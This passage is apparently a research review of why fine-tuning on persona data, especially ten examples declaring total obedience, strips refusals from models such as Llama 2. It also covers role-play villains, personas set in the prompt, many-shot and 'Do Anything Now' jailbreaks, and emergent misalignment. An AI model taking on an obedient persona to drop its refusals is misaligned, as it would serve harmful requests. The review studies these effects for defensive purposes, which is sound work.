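Xie and colleagues propose that the persona data works through overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it handles other requests badly. The five declarations of obedience share whole sentences, so training strengthens the same words repeatedly. On this view, the overfitted model becomes so sensitive to further changes in its weights that training it on even harmless answers can remove its refusals. The researchers measured this sensitivity directly only on other training data, so their evidence for the persona examples is what happened when they altered the set.

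They tested several altered versions on Llama 2. Attack success fell sharply when they either rewrote the five declarations in more varied sentences or replaced them with five more everyday tasks. It rose when they gave all five questions about identity the same answer. The last test needs to be repeated, because the altered set has identical answers according to the text but is the original set doubled according to the results caption.

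The results for the reworded declarations are hard to explain by identity. These declarations promise obedience at least as strongly as the originals, and one rules out ethical constraints altogether, yet they did less damage. The first-words account doesn't easily explain the version made up entirely of tasks, which also did less damage even though all ten of its answers had the fixed affirmative opening, compared with five in the original.

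Xie and colleagues rely most on the reordering result, in which attack success fell from 78% to as little as 8%. Shuffling doesn't change the meaning of the set, so they suspect that the make-up of the data, rather than a change of identity, could be the main cause. They suggest that the original order works because the near-identical declarations come before the more varied tasks.

Whether order can matter depends on the batch size, the number of examples that go into each update. When all ten examples are in every update, one step of training is

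$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{10} \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, η for the step size and ∇ℓᵢ for the gradient of example *i*, the direction of change in the weights that would most increase the penalty on that example. A sum is the same in any order, so shuffling the examples changes nothing apart from tiny rounding errors. With one example per update, each example changes the weights before the next gradient is computed, so the order can affect the result.

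Qi and colleagues used batches of ten for Llama 2 in the original study, so every update included all ten examples. Xie and colleagues write that they used the same settings for their comparison, but their appendix gives a batch size of one for every model. If they did use batches of ten, the order cannot have caused the drop, and chance differences between runs are a more likely cause. If they used batches of one, the order may well have mattered in their runs, but it cannot explain the original result on Llama 2. (It could have mattered for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI's service trained.)

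Zheng and colleagues also put all ten examples in every update, so the order of the examples had no effect. After ten updates, Llama 2 failed to refuse 99.8% of the requests in AdvBench, averaged over three runs. This shows that the ten examples can reliably remove refusals from Llama 2 under those conditions, but we can infer little from the figure about how useful the answers were.

The size of the reordering effect is also uncertain. The 8% is the worst case among the shuffled runs, but Xie and colleagues' main comparison, which also used shuffled persona data, gives 50% for the same model. Some of the gap may be because the main comparison used all of AdvBench and the reordering test used only part of it.

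Repetition could still matter even if order has no effect. If five examples have the same gradient, the sum of their gradients is five times as long as one gradient. If the five gradients are equally long but at right angles to each other, the sum is only √5 (about 2.2) times as long. Near-identical answers can therefore push the weights further in one direction than varied answers do. This is only a rough guide, since common training methods rescale each update, but it would explain why rewording the declarations weakened the attack.

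The harder problem for the repetition account is that it doesn't explain why refusals fall rather than rise. Overfitting can explain why ten examples change a model so much, but a model overfitted to a repeated refusal would refuse more, at least at first. Something in the content of the persona data has to push the model towards compliance. Fine-tuning a model on ten near-identical answers about a shop's opening hours would test whether repetition alone is enough to reduce refusals.

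Repetition isn't necessary for the loss of refusals either. In Xie and colleagues' comparison of ten models, training on Alpaca's 52,000 varied examples gave an average attack success rate of 38.7%, compared with 32.2% for the shuffled persona data. The researchers also suggest that stronger models resist the persona data better because weaker ones are easier to "persuade" into obedience. That explanation relies on the content of the data, so it is closer to one based on identity than to one based on repetition.

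### Forgetting how to apply what the model knows

Developers may use more than 100,000 examples to teach a model safe behaviour, so it seems implausible that ten examples could erase everything it learned. Zheng and colleagues distinguish a model's knowledge from its ability to apply that knowledge to a task, which they call task alignment. They argue that training on something new can quickly disrupt task alignment while leaving the knowledge nearly intact. They call the resulting drop in performance "spurious forgetting", because the model still has the knowledge it appears to have lost.

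Their clearest evidence comes from a small model that they trained from scratch on invented biographies, so they knew exactly what it had learned and when. The model first learned facts about 100,000 people, such as their birthdays and employers, and then learned to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 updates, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

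To find out whether the model still had the old facts, they retrained it on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the second half returned to nearly 100% when they retrained the model after the first 150 updates, and to 96% when they retrained it at the end of training on the new people. The retraining data contained nothing about the people in the test, so the model must have kept those facts and lost only the ability to give them as answers.

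They saw a similar recovery in a larger model, Llama 3, while teaching it eight tasks in sequence. Its score on classifying the tone of financial statements fell from 37% to 0% after training on science questions. The score then rose to 62% after training on arithmetic, which could not have taught the model anything about financial statements.

For refusals, the researchers started with the Llama 2 model that had failed to refuse 99.8% of harmful requests after persona training. They gave the original Llama 2 ten harmful requests from outside the test set, and it refused all ten. They then trained the persona model on these requests and refusals for ten passes, with the same batch size as before. The share of harmful requests it failed to refuse fell to 0.77%, about 4 of the 520 in AdvBench.

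The ten refusals used for the recovery covered topics such as cheating in exams and false alibis, but in the printed answers the recovered model also refuses requests about bombs and identity theft. The test requests still addressed the model by its obedient name, although the recovery examples did not. If the model had lost the ability to recognise harmful requests, ten examples would be unlikely to restore it so widely.

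But the model could have learned to refuse almost everything. One of the ten recovery requests asks how to evict a tenant legally, and the target answer declines to help with an illegal eviction. Zheng and colleagues report the recovered model's behaviour only on harmful requests, so their figure doesn't show whether the model recognises harm or refuses indiscriminately. The biography experiment avoids this problem because no single answer could be right for thousands of different people.

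The first-words account can explain the recovery too. Each of the ten target answers opens with "I cannot" or "I apologize", so the training may only have restored a refusing opening. The test on the base version of Llama 2 showed that even a model with no safety training seldom gives a harmful answer after such an opening. To show that the persona model had kept something from its safety training, researchers would have to train a model that never had safety training on the same ten refusals, then compare how well the two models separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

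The recovery also does not show that identity is irrelevant. At least two of the ten refusals include the original model's description of itself as "just an AI" with ethical guidelines, so the recovery data brings back some of the old self-description along with the refusals. Using ten refusals without any self-description would be a cleaner test.

Zheng and colleagues also found that early layers contribute heavily to the loss of task alignment. When they kept the first six layers of Llama 2 fixed during persona training, the model failed to refuse only 1.15% of harmful requests, compared with 79.6% when they fixed three. But fixing more layers may just prevent the model from learning the persona. In one printed answer, the model with fixed layers still calls itself an AI language model, which suggests that it had not fully learned the new identity.

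Even if the forgetting account is right about what remains in the model, it doesn't explain why persona data does so much more damage than other data. Zheng and colleagues expect disruption when a new task has a similar format to an old one but requires a different kind of answer. Ordinary instruction data has the same format of request and answer, but it usually removes far fewer refusals. The account needs another reason why the obedient answers conflict so strongly with refusing. It could be their opening words, their repetition or the identity they describe.

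### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A direct test would vary four ingredients independently: the new name, the duty to obey, the affirmative opening and the repetition. Each would be either present or absent, giving 2⁴ = 16 datasets. Everything else would stay the same, including the everyday tasks, the number and length of the answers, and the training settings. Researchers would then test each model with the persona prompt and with a neutral one, for 32 results.

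To separate the affirmative opening from repetition, the answers would need to agree in different words, such as "Sure" in one and "Happy to help" in another. To separate the duty to obey from the new name, a model could promise to obey every instruction while keeping its original name. To test repetition without a persona, the answers would need to be nearly identical and about a neutral subject.

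Existing studies cover only a few of these combinations. The table shows the closest ones. The rates come from different judges and test sets, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Training data | New name | Duty to obey | Affirmative opening | Repetition | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten examples | Yes | Yes | Half of the answers | Strong | 68% to 99.8% on Llama 2 across three studies |
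| Ten examples with varied declarations | Yes | Yes | Half of the answers | Weaker | Well below the 78% for the original set in the same study |
| Ten tasks with the persona's opening | Yes | Yes, in the opening | All answers | Opening only | Well below the 78% for the original set in the same study |
| 100 tasks with the persona's opening | Yes | Yes, in the opening | All answers | Opening only | 82% to 90% on three newer models |
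| Ten ordinary how-to questions | No | No | No | No | 4.4% on Llama 2 |

The last row is the closest to the plain control that the 2023 study lacked. Xie and colleagues ran it as a check in a different experiment, with ordinary answers and no system prompt. In the same study, shuffled persona data gave 50% on the same model. Ten harmless examples are therefore not enough by themselves to remove most of Llama 2's refusals, and something in the persona data weakens refusals further. But the how-to answers are much longer than the persona answers, so the two sets differ in more than the four ingredients.

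In the two rows made up only of tasks, Zhang and colleagues found a large effect from 100 tasks with the persona's opening, while Xie and colleagues found a much smaller one from ten such tasks, using different models and training settings. The result for the larger set suggests that questions about identity are unnecessary when there are enough examples, but the opening itself states the name and the duty to obey. Neither row tests the effect of "Of course" alone.

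Each explanation makes a prediction about the missing combinations. If the opening words cause the loss of refusals, answers that agree without mentioning a persona should remove most of them. If repetition causes it, near-identical neutral answers should do the same. If both datasets leave refusals mostly intact but varied promises of obedience remove them, the declared duty is the more likely cause. The forgetting explanation doesn't predict which dataset does the most damage, but if it is correct, training on a few refusals on some topics should restore refusals on others without making the model refuse harmless requests.

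The neutral prompt can also be used to test the first-words account, if researchers record how each answer begins as well as whether it is harmful. If a persona-trained model stops using its fixed opening under the neutral prompt but still answers harmful requests, the opening cannot explain why it doesn't refuse.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) varies only the identity prompt during training and measures emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example. Qwen2.5-32B normally receives a default prompt that tells it that it is Qwen. Removing this prompt during training reduced misalignment on three datasets and more than halved it on one set of risky financial advice. A prompt that merely states the model's usual identity can therefore change what it learns from the same examples. The study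 did not measure refusals, so the effect on persona data could be different.

*Beyond Creed* (2026) isolates the effect of identity language in data that teaches refusals by comparing two closely matched versions of a training set. The first frames each refusal as a matter of religious and moral identity. The second keeps the requests and refusals but replaces the identity language with concrete reasons, such as a medical risk. The study presents the second version as a strong alternative to the first, which suggests that refusals can be taught without a persona. A persona may still play a part in removing refusals, and rewriting obedience data in the same way could test this.

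The full design would need repeated runs. If every dataset had the standard deviation of 11.6 percentage points that Hu and colleagues found for one persona mixture, comparing two datasets with five runs each would give a standard error of 11.6 × √(1/5 + 1/5), or about 7.3 points. Crossing the ingredients, with five runs for each of the 16 datasets, would allow all 80 runs to be used to estimate the average effect of the affirmative opening. Forty runs would have the opening and 40 would not, which would reduce the standard error to about 2.6 points.

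None of the studies in the table tests a new name without a duty to obey. This case matters most to companies, because it is what they train when they put their own brand on a model. The explanations based on openings and repetition predict that adding a new name to varied, ordinary answers would do no more damage than the same answers without it. If it did more, a change of identity would matter even when the new identity has nothing to do with obedience.

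## Fictional characters and personality traits: persona data that weakens or strengthens refusals

Role-play data trains a model to speak as a particular character, with a new name and personality, and developers often use it to build character chatbots. This data changes how often the model refuses, even though it doesn't require the model to obey anyone. Villains weaken refusals far more than dignified or kindly characters do. A warm personality can make a model less safe, while some personality data strengthens refusals. The size and direction of the change also depend on the training method.

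### Training on 95 characters

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each of 95 characters. The data came from RoleBench, a collection of in-character answers, many of them for film characters. Some of its questions are general instructions, and others are about the character's own life and knowledge. The original model refused 98.46% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. The 95 fine-tuned models refused an average of 74.78%, about 123 fewer requests per model.

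For a closer look, the researchers sorted the characters into positive, negative and hard to classify, and drew ten from the three groups. They give exact refusal rates for four of the ten:

| Character | Group | Refusal rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Queen Catherine | Positive | 94.0% |
| Stephen Hawking | Positive | 88.9% |
| Gaston, the hunter in *Beauty and the Beast* | Negative | 44.7% |
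| Freddy Krueger, the killer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street* | Negative | 23.5% |

The original model refused between 91.4% and 98.5% of requests, depending on the test set, so training on Queen Catherine may have barely lowered its refusal rate. Zhao and colleagues conclude that training on more villainous characters reduces refusals more. They sorted the characters by their own judgement and acknowledge that some labels may be wrong, but nobody is likely to dispute the labels for these four.

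The difference between characters is better evidence than the average loss, because the study didn't train a model on the same instructions with plain answers, which would show how much of that loss comes from role-play. The Queen Catherine and Freddy Krueger models started from the same weights and learned from the same type of data, but their refusal rates differ by about 70 percentage points, far more than chance differences between runs are likely to produce. Most of that gap must come from something in the characters' answers.

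The explanation based on opening words doesn't easily account for this gap. Both characters replace a chat model's usual opening with their own way of speaking, yet only one of them lost most of its refusals. The explanation could still be right if the queen's formal manner is closer to the original model's openings than Krueger's taunts are, but nobody has measured this.

Averaged over the ten characters, the refusal rate on AdvBench fell less for other models than for Llama 3, which dropped to 76.4%. Qwen2.5 7B fell from 99.0% to 88.2%, and Gemma 2 9B from 99.4% to 93.1%. Using LoRA instead of training all the weights raised Llama 3's rate to 87.8% but lowered Gemma 2's to 85.0%.

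GPT-4o judged only whether an answer explicitly rejected the question, not whether it would help someone do harm. In one published example, a user asks what would happen if he gave his mother bleach to drink. The original model warns that it could kill her, and the Gaston model laughs and boasts that no one drinks like Gaston. Neither answer explicitly refuses or contains instructions, but the Gaston model's answer is much worse.

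### How harmless are a villain's lines?

Freddy Krueger murders children, so in-character answers about his life probably include some cruelty. A filter for violent content might catch them, but Zhao and colleagues do not report running one. RoleBench is not designed as explicitly harmful data, but some of its lines may still be harmful. Gaston is the better test because he is mainly vain and rude. The model fine-tuned to play him still lost about half of its refusals.

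The study does include a rough measure of how harmful the data is, which the researchers devised for a protective training method. They tested the original model with two prompts: one described the character, and the other added an instruction to ignore moral and legal limits. They labelled a training example "harmful" if the model was more likely to produce the example's answer with the second prompt.

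This test labelled 40.4% of Krueger's examples and 41.3% of Gaston's as harmful, compared with 27.2% of Queen Catherine's and 19.7% of Hawking's. The label can't mean forbidden content, since it was applied to nearly a fifth of Hawking's lines, which are about physics and his life. When the researchers read Gaston's labelled lines, they found them more abrasive and exaggerated than his other lines. The unsafe prompt also includes an instruction to be disrespectful, so a line could be labelled harmful just for its rude tone.

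The measure separates the two villains from the other two characters, but within each pair it does not predict how often the models refused. Krueger and Gaston have almost the same share of labelled lines, yet Krueger's model refused about half as often. Hawking's model refused less often than Queen Catherine's, even though he has fewer labelled lines.

*Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that safety training makes models less convincing at playing villains. Training a model on a villain's lines may therefore undo some of that safety training and leave the model less restrained, even when the lines contain nothing dangerous.

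### Bland answers with an outlook

Text without the obvious unpleasantness of a villain's lines can also change a model's behaviour well outside the subject of its training data. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, an ICML workshop paper, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics. One set of answers leaned right, another leaned left and a third was balanced. All were in dry academic prose and passed moderation.

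The researchers then asked about unrelated topics, such as criminal justice, the environment and holidays. The model trained on right-leaning answers moved right on most of them, and the one trained on left-leaning answers moved left. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, hardly changed. Eight of the test questions asked what the model thought of a particular group of people. The right-trained model gave an extreme answer to these in 28% of samples, and the original model never did. A model trained on 100 chatty answers from a conservative country-music fan did so in 51%.

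Putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt reproduced most of the shift that fine-tuning caused on economics questions, but much less of the shift on other topics.

Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers an identity from the answers and applies it elsewhere. The voice of the answers seems to matter, since rewriting the economics answers in ChatGPT's usual style, with the same content, weakened the effect. In another experiment, they rewrote scientifically accurate answers about food safety in the tone of a wellness magazine. After training on these, the model pushed back less when users described dangerous delusions, and its score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.58. This is the closest the study comes to measuring refusals, though failing to correct a user is different from answering a forbidden request.

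Some of the results do not fit a coherent character. Models trained on right-leaning data became more likely to choose a right turn at a fork in the road, which looks more like word association than a political view. The model trained on right-leaning economics data also gave more extreme answers to prompts about hard-left views, and its score on them rose from 0.11 to 0.31. Training may have made the model less cautious in general as well as shifting its politics. Graham and colleagues say in a summary of the work that they do not yet know the mechanism.

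The effect was smaller in Gemma 3 12B, an open model. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data roughly halved the leftward shift, and the rightward shift remained significant in only two of ten topic areas.

### Adversarial training on personality statements

Personality data can also reduce harmful answers. In Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, the researchers describe a method called Latent Personality Alignment. It uses 66 short statements from a public collection of personality-test items. The statements describe someone careless, unkind or emotionally unstable ("I insult people" is one), and none mentions a harmful request. The training repeats three steps:

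1. The model reads a statement, under a prompt that asks whether it agrees or disagrees. The target answer is always "I do not agree with this statement."
2. An algorithm searches for a small disturbance to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, that would make it agree instead.
3. With that disturbance in place, training adjusts the weights so that the model disagrees anyway.

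For a statement *x* with activations *h*(*x*), the second and third steps are

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \log p_\theta(\text{agree} \mid h(x) + \delta)$$

$$\min_\theta \; -\log p_\theta(\text{disagree} \mid h(x) + \delta^*)$$

Here δ is the disturbance, ε is the limit on its size, and θ is the model's weights. Plain fine-tuning, in which δ is zero, might change very little. If a model already disagrees with "I insult people" 99% of the time, the penalty is only about 0.01, so training has almost nothing to correct. Adding the disturbance makes the penalty large.

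After 30 rounds of training, the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B was close to zero, both for plain harmful requests and for five automated jailbreak methods. General ability hardly changed. With the same settings, only eight rounds reduced the rate for plain requests on Mistral 7B from 79% to 33%.

The model also refused more harmless requests. On 1,000 requests that look alarming but are safe, its refusal rate rose from 53% to 66%. After standard adversarial training, which uses thousands of harmful requests paired with refusals, the rate was 99%.

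Attack success also fell to a low level in the study's control runs, which is evidence against the idea that a good character strengthens refusals just as a bad one weakens them. In one run, the researchers swapped the answers, so that the model learned to agree with the unpleasant statements and disagree with the pleasant ones. If the personality were responsible, attack success should have risen in this run. In other runs, they paired statements and answers at random or used traits unrelated to safety, such as artistic interests.

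Those versions did much more damage to general ability. When attack success had fallen to 5%, the main version scored at least 19% higher on a knowledge test than any alternative. The choice of statements therefore affects how much general ability the model loses, but much of the protection may come from the adversarial procedure. Some of the protection may even come from the damage, because a model that has lost general ability will seldom produce a usable harmful answer.

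The repeated "I do not agree" might also have taught the model to reject things in general. That can't be the whole explanation, because versions that included agreement with pleasant statements reached similar attack success rates. A sentence in the training prompt also allowed the model to decline statements that conflicted with its values and gave it a refusal phrase. When Merzouk and colleagues removed that sentence and trained again, attack success on plain requests was still only 4%.

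Two more runs would help separate the effect of the character from the effect of the training method. One would use plain fine-tuning on the same 66 statements, and the other would apply the adversarial procedure to a villain's lines.

### Kind characters under ordinary fine-tuning

*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a mirror image of the villain data because it uses ordinary supervised training. The researchers had a language model invent a kind, honest and principled character. They generated that character's answers to questions from personality tests and a survey of social values, then expanded these into longer scenarios. Compared with models given standard safety training, models trained on this data were generally harder to mislead by supplying the first words of a harmful answer, and they refused fewer harmless requests.

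The training set also includes a small number of harmful prompts that the character refuses. Pang and colleagues added these deliberately to link the character with refusing, so they may account for some of the gains. Most of the gains were in base models, which rarely refused to begin with. The result supports adding a good character to safety training but does not show that the character would be enough without the refusals.

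Kindness alone can have the opposite effect. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained four models on several sets of supportive conversations, each with 1,431 examples. They tested the models on 300 of the harmful requests that Qi and colleagues wrote. The table shows how often the models complied.

| Training data | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
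|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 59.7% | 36.7% | 94.3% |
| General empathetic conversations | 75.0% | 88.3% | 59.0% | 89.7% |
| Conversations with disagreeable users | 36.0% | 43.3% | 34.3% | 51.3% |

The empathetic conversations made three of the four models much less safe. The fourth, Llama 3.1, already complied with nearly everything. Training on the conversations in the last row, whose users are sceptical, blunt and hard to please, made all four models safer. The large improvement on Llama 3.1 probably overstates how well the method works, because Cheung and Yang picked this type of user after trying ten personality groups on that model with the same test.

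In a second experiment, the researchers rewrote one set of conversations in different ways. Making only the users more disagreeable recovered much of the safety but did not make the models warmer. The training objective scores only the answers, which had not changed, so the users' messages must have worked by changing the situation in which the model learned to give those answers. When the researchers also rewrote the answers to be warm and calming, the models became both warmer and safer than they had been before training.

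An answer that comforts a pleasant user may teach a model to go along with people, while a calm answer to a hostile user can show the model how to be kind while setting a limit. "Kind" is therefore too vague to predict how a persona will affect refusals. The data also has to show how the character responds when someone pushes for something it should not give.

### Personas in the prompt

A persona can change refusals without any training. Cao (2026), in *Making Your LLMs More Objective*, gave three small open models one-sentence system prompts describing a role or trait. Some roles encouraged compliance, such as an unfiltered AI with no restrictions. Other prompts described ordinary jobs, such as librarian, or personality traits, such as empathy or conscientiousness. The table compares the models' decisions with and without twelve of these prompts.

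| Model | Requests | Refused with no trait | Average change in refusal rate, up or down | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Harmful | 71.4% | 6.4 points | 12.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Harmless | 14.0% | 6.9 points | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | Harmful | 93.9% | 4.5 points | 9.1% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | Harmless | 22.0% | 13.1 points | 21.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Harmful | 77.0% | 12.7 points | 18.1% |
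| Gemma 4 E2B | Harmless | 25.4% | 11.8 points | 20.3% |

The last two columns differ because reversals in opposite directions cancel out in the refusal rate. Suppose a trait turns a share *a* of decisions from refusal to compliance and a share *b* the other way. The refusal rate changes by |*a* − *b*|, while the share of reversed decisions is *a* + *b*. The smaller of the two shares is then

$$\min(a,b) = \frac{(a+b) - |a-b|}{2}$$

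For Llama 3.2 on harmful requests, the smaller share is about 3% and the larger is 9.4%. A typical trait therefore shifts most of the affected decisions in one direction and a substantial minority in the other. A company that checks only the overall refusal rate after changing a system prompt would miss many of these reversals.

Two examples from Llama 3.2 show how poorly a trait's wording predicts its effect. With no trait, the model refused to write a deceptive article about the origins of the Korean War. It also refused as a paediatrician, chemistry teacher, software engineer or librarian, but wrote the article when told to be agreeable, conscientious, bold or empathetic. With no trait, it answered a harmless question about how a researcher could get access to classified documents, but it refused under nine of the twelve prompts, including the librarian and even the unfiltered AI with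 no restrictions. Cao chose these two requests to illustrate the problem, so their effects are larger than average.

A prompt can also describe a character whose job is to refuse. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) wrote a "Safety Monitor" persona and tested it on JailbreakBench, a set of attempts to get past refusals. The persona raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9%. A much shorter version produced about half that gain.

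The benefit varied between models. On the same benchmark, the persona raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate from 19.0% to 29.1% but left Mistral 7B's at 68.4%. It had almost no effect on two models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Both refused none of the requests without the persona, and their rates stayed at or near zero with it on all three safety benchmarks. Hu, Rostami and Thomason conclude that the imitation training had destroyed the models' earlier refusals, and that a persona in the prompt can only amplify behaviour that is still there. If they are right, a protective prompt might help the Freddy Krueger model, which still refused 23.5% of requests, but it could not be relied on to restore the refusals that training had removed.

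## The persona account: training examples as evidence about a character

A model trained on a villain's lines refuses less, even though the lines contain no instruction to stop refusing. One explanation is that training examples give a model evidence about which character it is playing, and the model then behaves as that character would in situations the examples don't cover. On this view, training on ten promises of obedience undoes refusals because an obedient character would make such promises, and such a character would not refuse. The explanations based on opening words, repetition and forgetting don't involve a character. *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay by Marks, Lindsey and Olah that the AI developer Anthropic released in February 2026, gives the fullest statement of the persona view.

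### The premises

Marks and colleagues claim no originality for the idea. They credit Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus in 2022, Hubinger and colleagues and Shanahan and colleagues in 2023, Byrnes in 2024 and nostalgebraist in 2025. Their essay gives the idea a name, sets out its premises and surveys the evidence. The premises are:

1. Pre-training, the stage in which a base model learns to predict text, teaches it a wide range of characters, including real people, fictional ones and machines. To continue a speech or a story well, the model has to represent what the speaker believes and wants.
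2. Some of these characters are candidates for the Assistant, whose lines the model writes in a chat. The Assistant could be helpful, rude or manipulative, and the model gives each possibility some weight.
3. Later training changes the weights. When an example pairs a request with an answer, candidates who would have given that answer gain weight and the others lose it.
4. The result is still a mixture of candidates, and the text of a conversation can shift it further. The Assistant's traits largely determine how the finished model behaves, so the way to predict its behaviour is to ask what the Assistant would do.

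The forum version of the essay, *the persona selection model*, also says the view allows that training can teach new skills, that the Assistant can differ from one conversation to another, and that the model can drop out of character. The essay applies the view to many-shot jailbreaks, which fill a prompt with invented exchanges in which the assistant complies with harmful requests. On this view, such a prompt gives the model overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything. Training on obedience data could provide similar evidence through harmless exchanges and an explicit statement that the Assistant always complies.

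The persona view is also consistent with evidence that the first few tokens of an answer matter. Marks and colleagues argue that once an answer begins by complying, the model infers that the Assistant is complying and continues accordingly.

### Ten examples as evidence

An invented calculation shows how a few examples could have a large effect. Suppose there are only two candidates, an obedient character *O* and the ordinary Assistant *A*. If the examples are independent, Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after *n* examples:

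$$\frac{P(O \mid \text{data})}{P(A \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(O)}{P(A)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(a_i \mid s_i, u_i, O)}{P(a_i \mid s_i, u_i, A)}$$

As before, *s* is the system prompt, *u* is the user's message and *a* is the answer. Each fraction after the product sign is how many times more likely the obedient character is to give that answer than the ordinary Assistant is.

If the obedient character starts with a weight of 1%, the odds are 1 to 99. If that character is three times as likely as the alternatives to give each answer, ten examples multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which raises them to about 596 to 1, a weight of 99.8%. If it is only 1.5 times as likely, ten examples multiply the odds by about 58, and the weight reaches 37%. Small differences in how strongly each example favors the obedient character therefore produce very different results.

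Real training violates several assumptions behind this calculation, the first being that the examples are independent. If exact repeats add no evidence, the original set has eight useful examples, and at a ratio of three the weight is still 98.5%. But one team wrote all ten examples for one purpose, with the same prompt and much of the same wording. If the whole set is therefore worth only three independent examples, the weight is just 21%.

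By this reasoning, varied declarations should be stronger evidence than near-identical ones. But Xie and colleagues found that rewording the declarations in more varied sentences weakened the attack on Llama 2. This is a problem for the simple version of the persona account, although repetition could still change the weights more without adding evidence.

Repeated passes over the same examples cause a similar problem. Someone who rereads ten pages learns nothing new about their author, but GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with few harmful requests after three passes and with most after ten. If every pass counted as fresh evidence, even the weaker ratio of 1.5 would raise the probability of the obedient character above 99.9% after three passes. A commenter on the LessWrong posting of *the persona selection model* suggests that fine-tuning approximates Bayesian reasoning but usually gives each new document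 more weight than a pre-training document.

The starting weight of 1% is also hard to justify. Even if the ordinary Assistant were only 1.01 times as likely as the obedient character to produce each safety example, 100,000 of them would reduce the odds of the obedient character by a factor with more than 400 digits. No set of ten examples could reverse that. Training doesn't accumulate evidence in this way, because each example changes the model's weights less once the model already gives the target answer a high probability. The thousandth refusal may therefore change very little, and a few examples may still be enough to bring back the obedient character.

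Finally, training in stages differs from multiplication because the order affects the result. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with security flaws, which produced broad misalignment. Further training on 120 secure answers reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%. When the researchers instead mixed 1,500 secure answers with 4,500 insecure ones, the model still became mildly misaligned. If order didn't matter, the 1,500 secure answers should have had a greater effect than the 120. Persona data may also have a larger effect because it comes after all of the safety training.

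### Support from emergent misalignment

The best evidence for the persona account comes from training on narrow bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained to write insecure code without telling the user also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that such code is more likely to come from someone malicious, subversive or sarcastic than from a competent, well-meaning assistant, so training on it makes the model more likely to act like those characters.

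Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same spread of misalignment after training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct advice in the same subjects did not become misaligned.

The researchers then looked for the change inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activations into many features. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training. They tested these by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs. Ten of them strongly affected misalignment.

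The strongest of the ten features responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a comic villain, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm. The tool had learned its features from pre-training text, so the bad training seems to have strengthened characters the model already represented, as the persona account predicts.

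A footnote in OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) connects this feature to refusals. In the chat version of GPT-4o, the feature is most active on jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt an abnormal persona, such as "Do Anything Now". But it represents a toxic character, and an obedient agent need not be toxic. A direct test would measure the feature's activity in a model fine-tuned on the ten obedience examples. Steering almost completely removed misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, but not in one trained on bad legal advice.

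Marks and colleagues also cite two results that are closer to harmless persona data. In one, a model that learned to use archaic bird names began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and gave the number of US states as 38. In the other, researchers trained a model on paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model replied in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. A description of a character can therefore change a model's behaviour even if the model never sees the character act that way. The declarations of obedience may work the same way, since they describe a character who would comply with harmful requests but never show it complying with one.

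### Malice and lost refusals are separate outcomes

Emergent misalignment and the loss of refusals are easy to confuse because both produce harmful answers. Betley and colleagues found that their insecure-code models behaved differently from models that simply accept harmful requests. A malicious model may volunteer harmful advice to someone who asked for help, while a model without refusals may give harmful answers only to people who ask for them.

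Wang and colleagues tested a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had made by removing refusals from the training data and then rewarding the model for answering every query. Its misalignment score was 7%, due to a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and it showed no general malice. When the helpful-only model and the ordinary one were trained on incorrect advice, both became broadly misaligned to about the same degree. A model can therefore comply with nearly every request without being generally malicious, and training on incorrect advice can make it malicious whether or not it learned to refuse.

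The two outcomes can still occur together. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training a model to stop refusing requests on one topic can cause misalignment on other topics. Extra training on the affected topics largely reversed the misalignment while refusals on the chosen topic stayed low, which again suggests that the two are separable.

Emergent misalignment therefore supports the persona account only indirectly. It suggests that training can change a model's character, but it doesn't show that obedience data removes refusals by doing so. An obedient character has no reason to give bad medical advice to someone who wants good advice. If the persona account is right, a model trained on the ten examples should answer harmful requests but remain honest and considerate with other users. If the model also became spiteful, that would suggest the data had strengthened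 a more malicious character, perhaps because stories about machines that promise total obedience often end badly.

### The difficulty of an explicit order to obey

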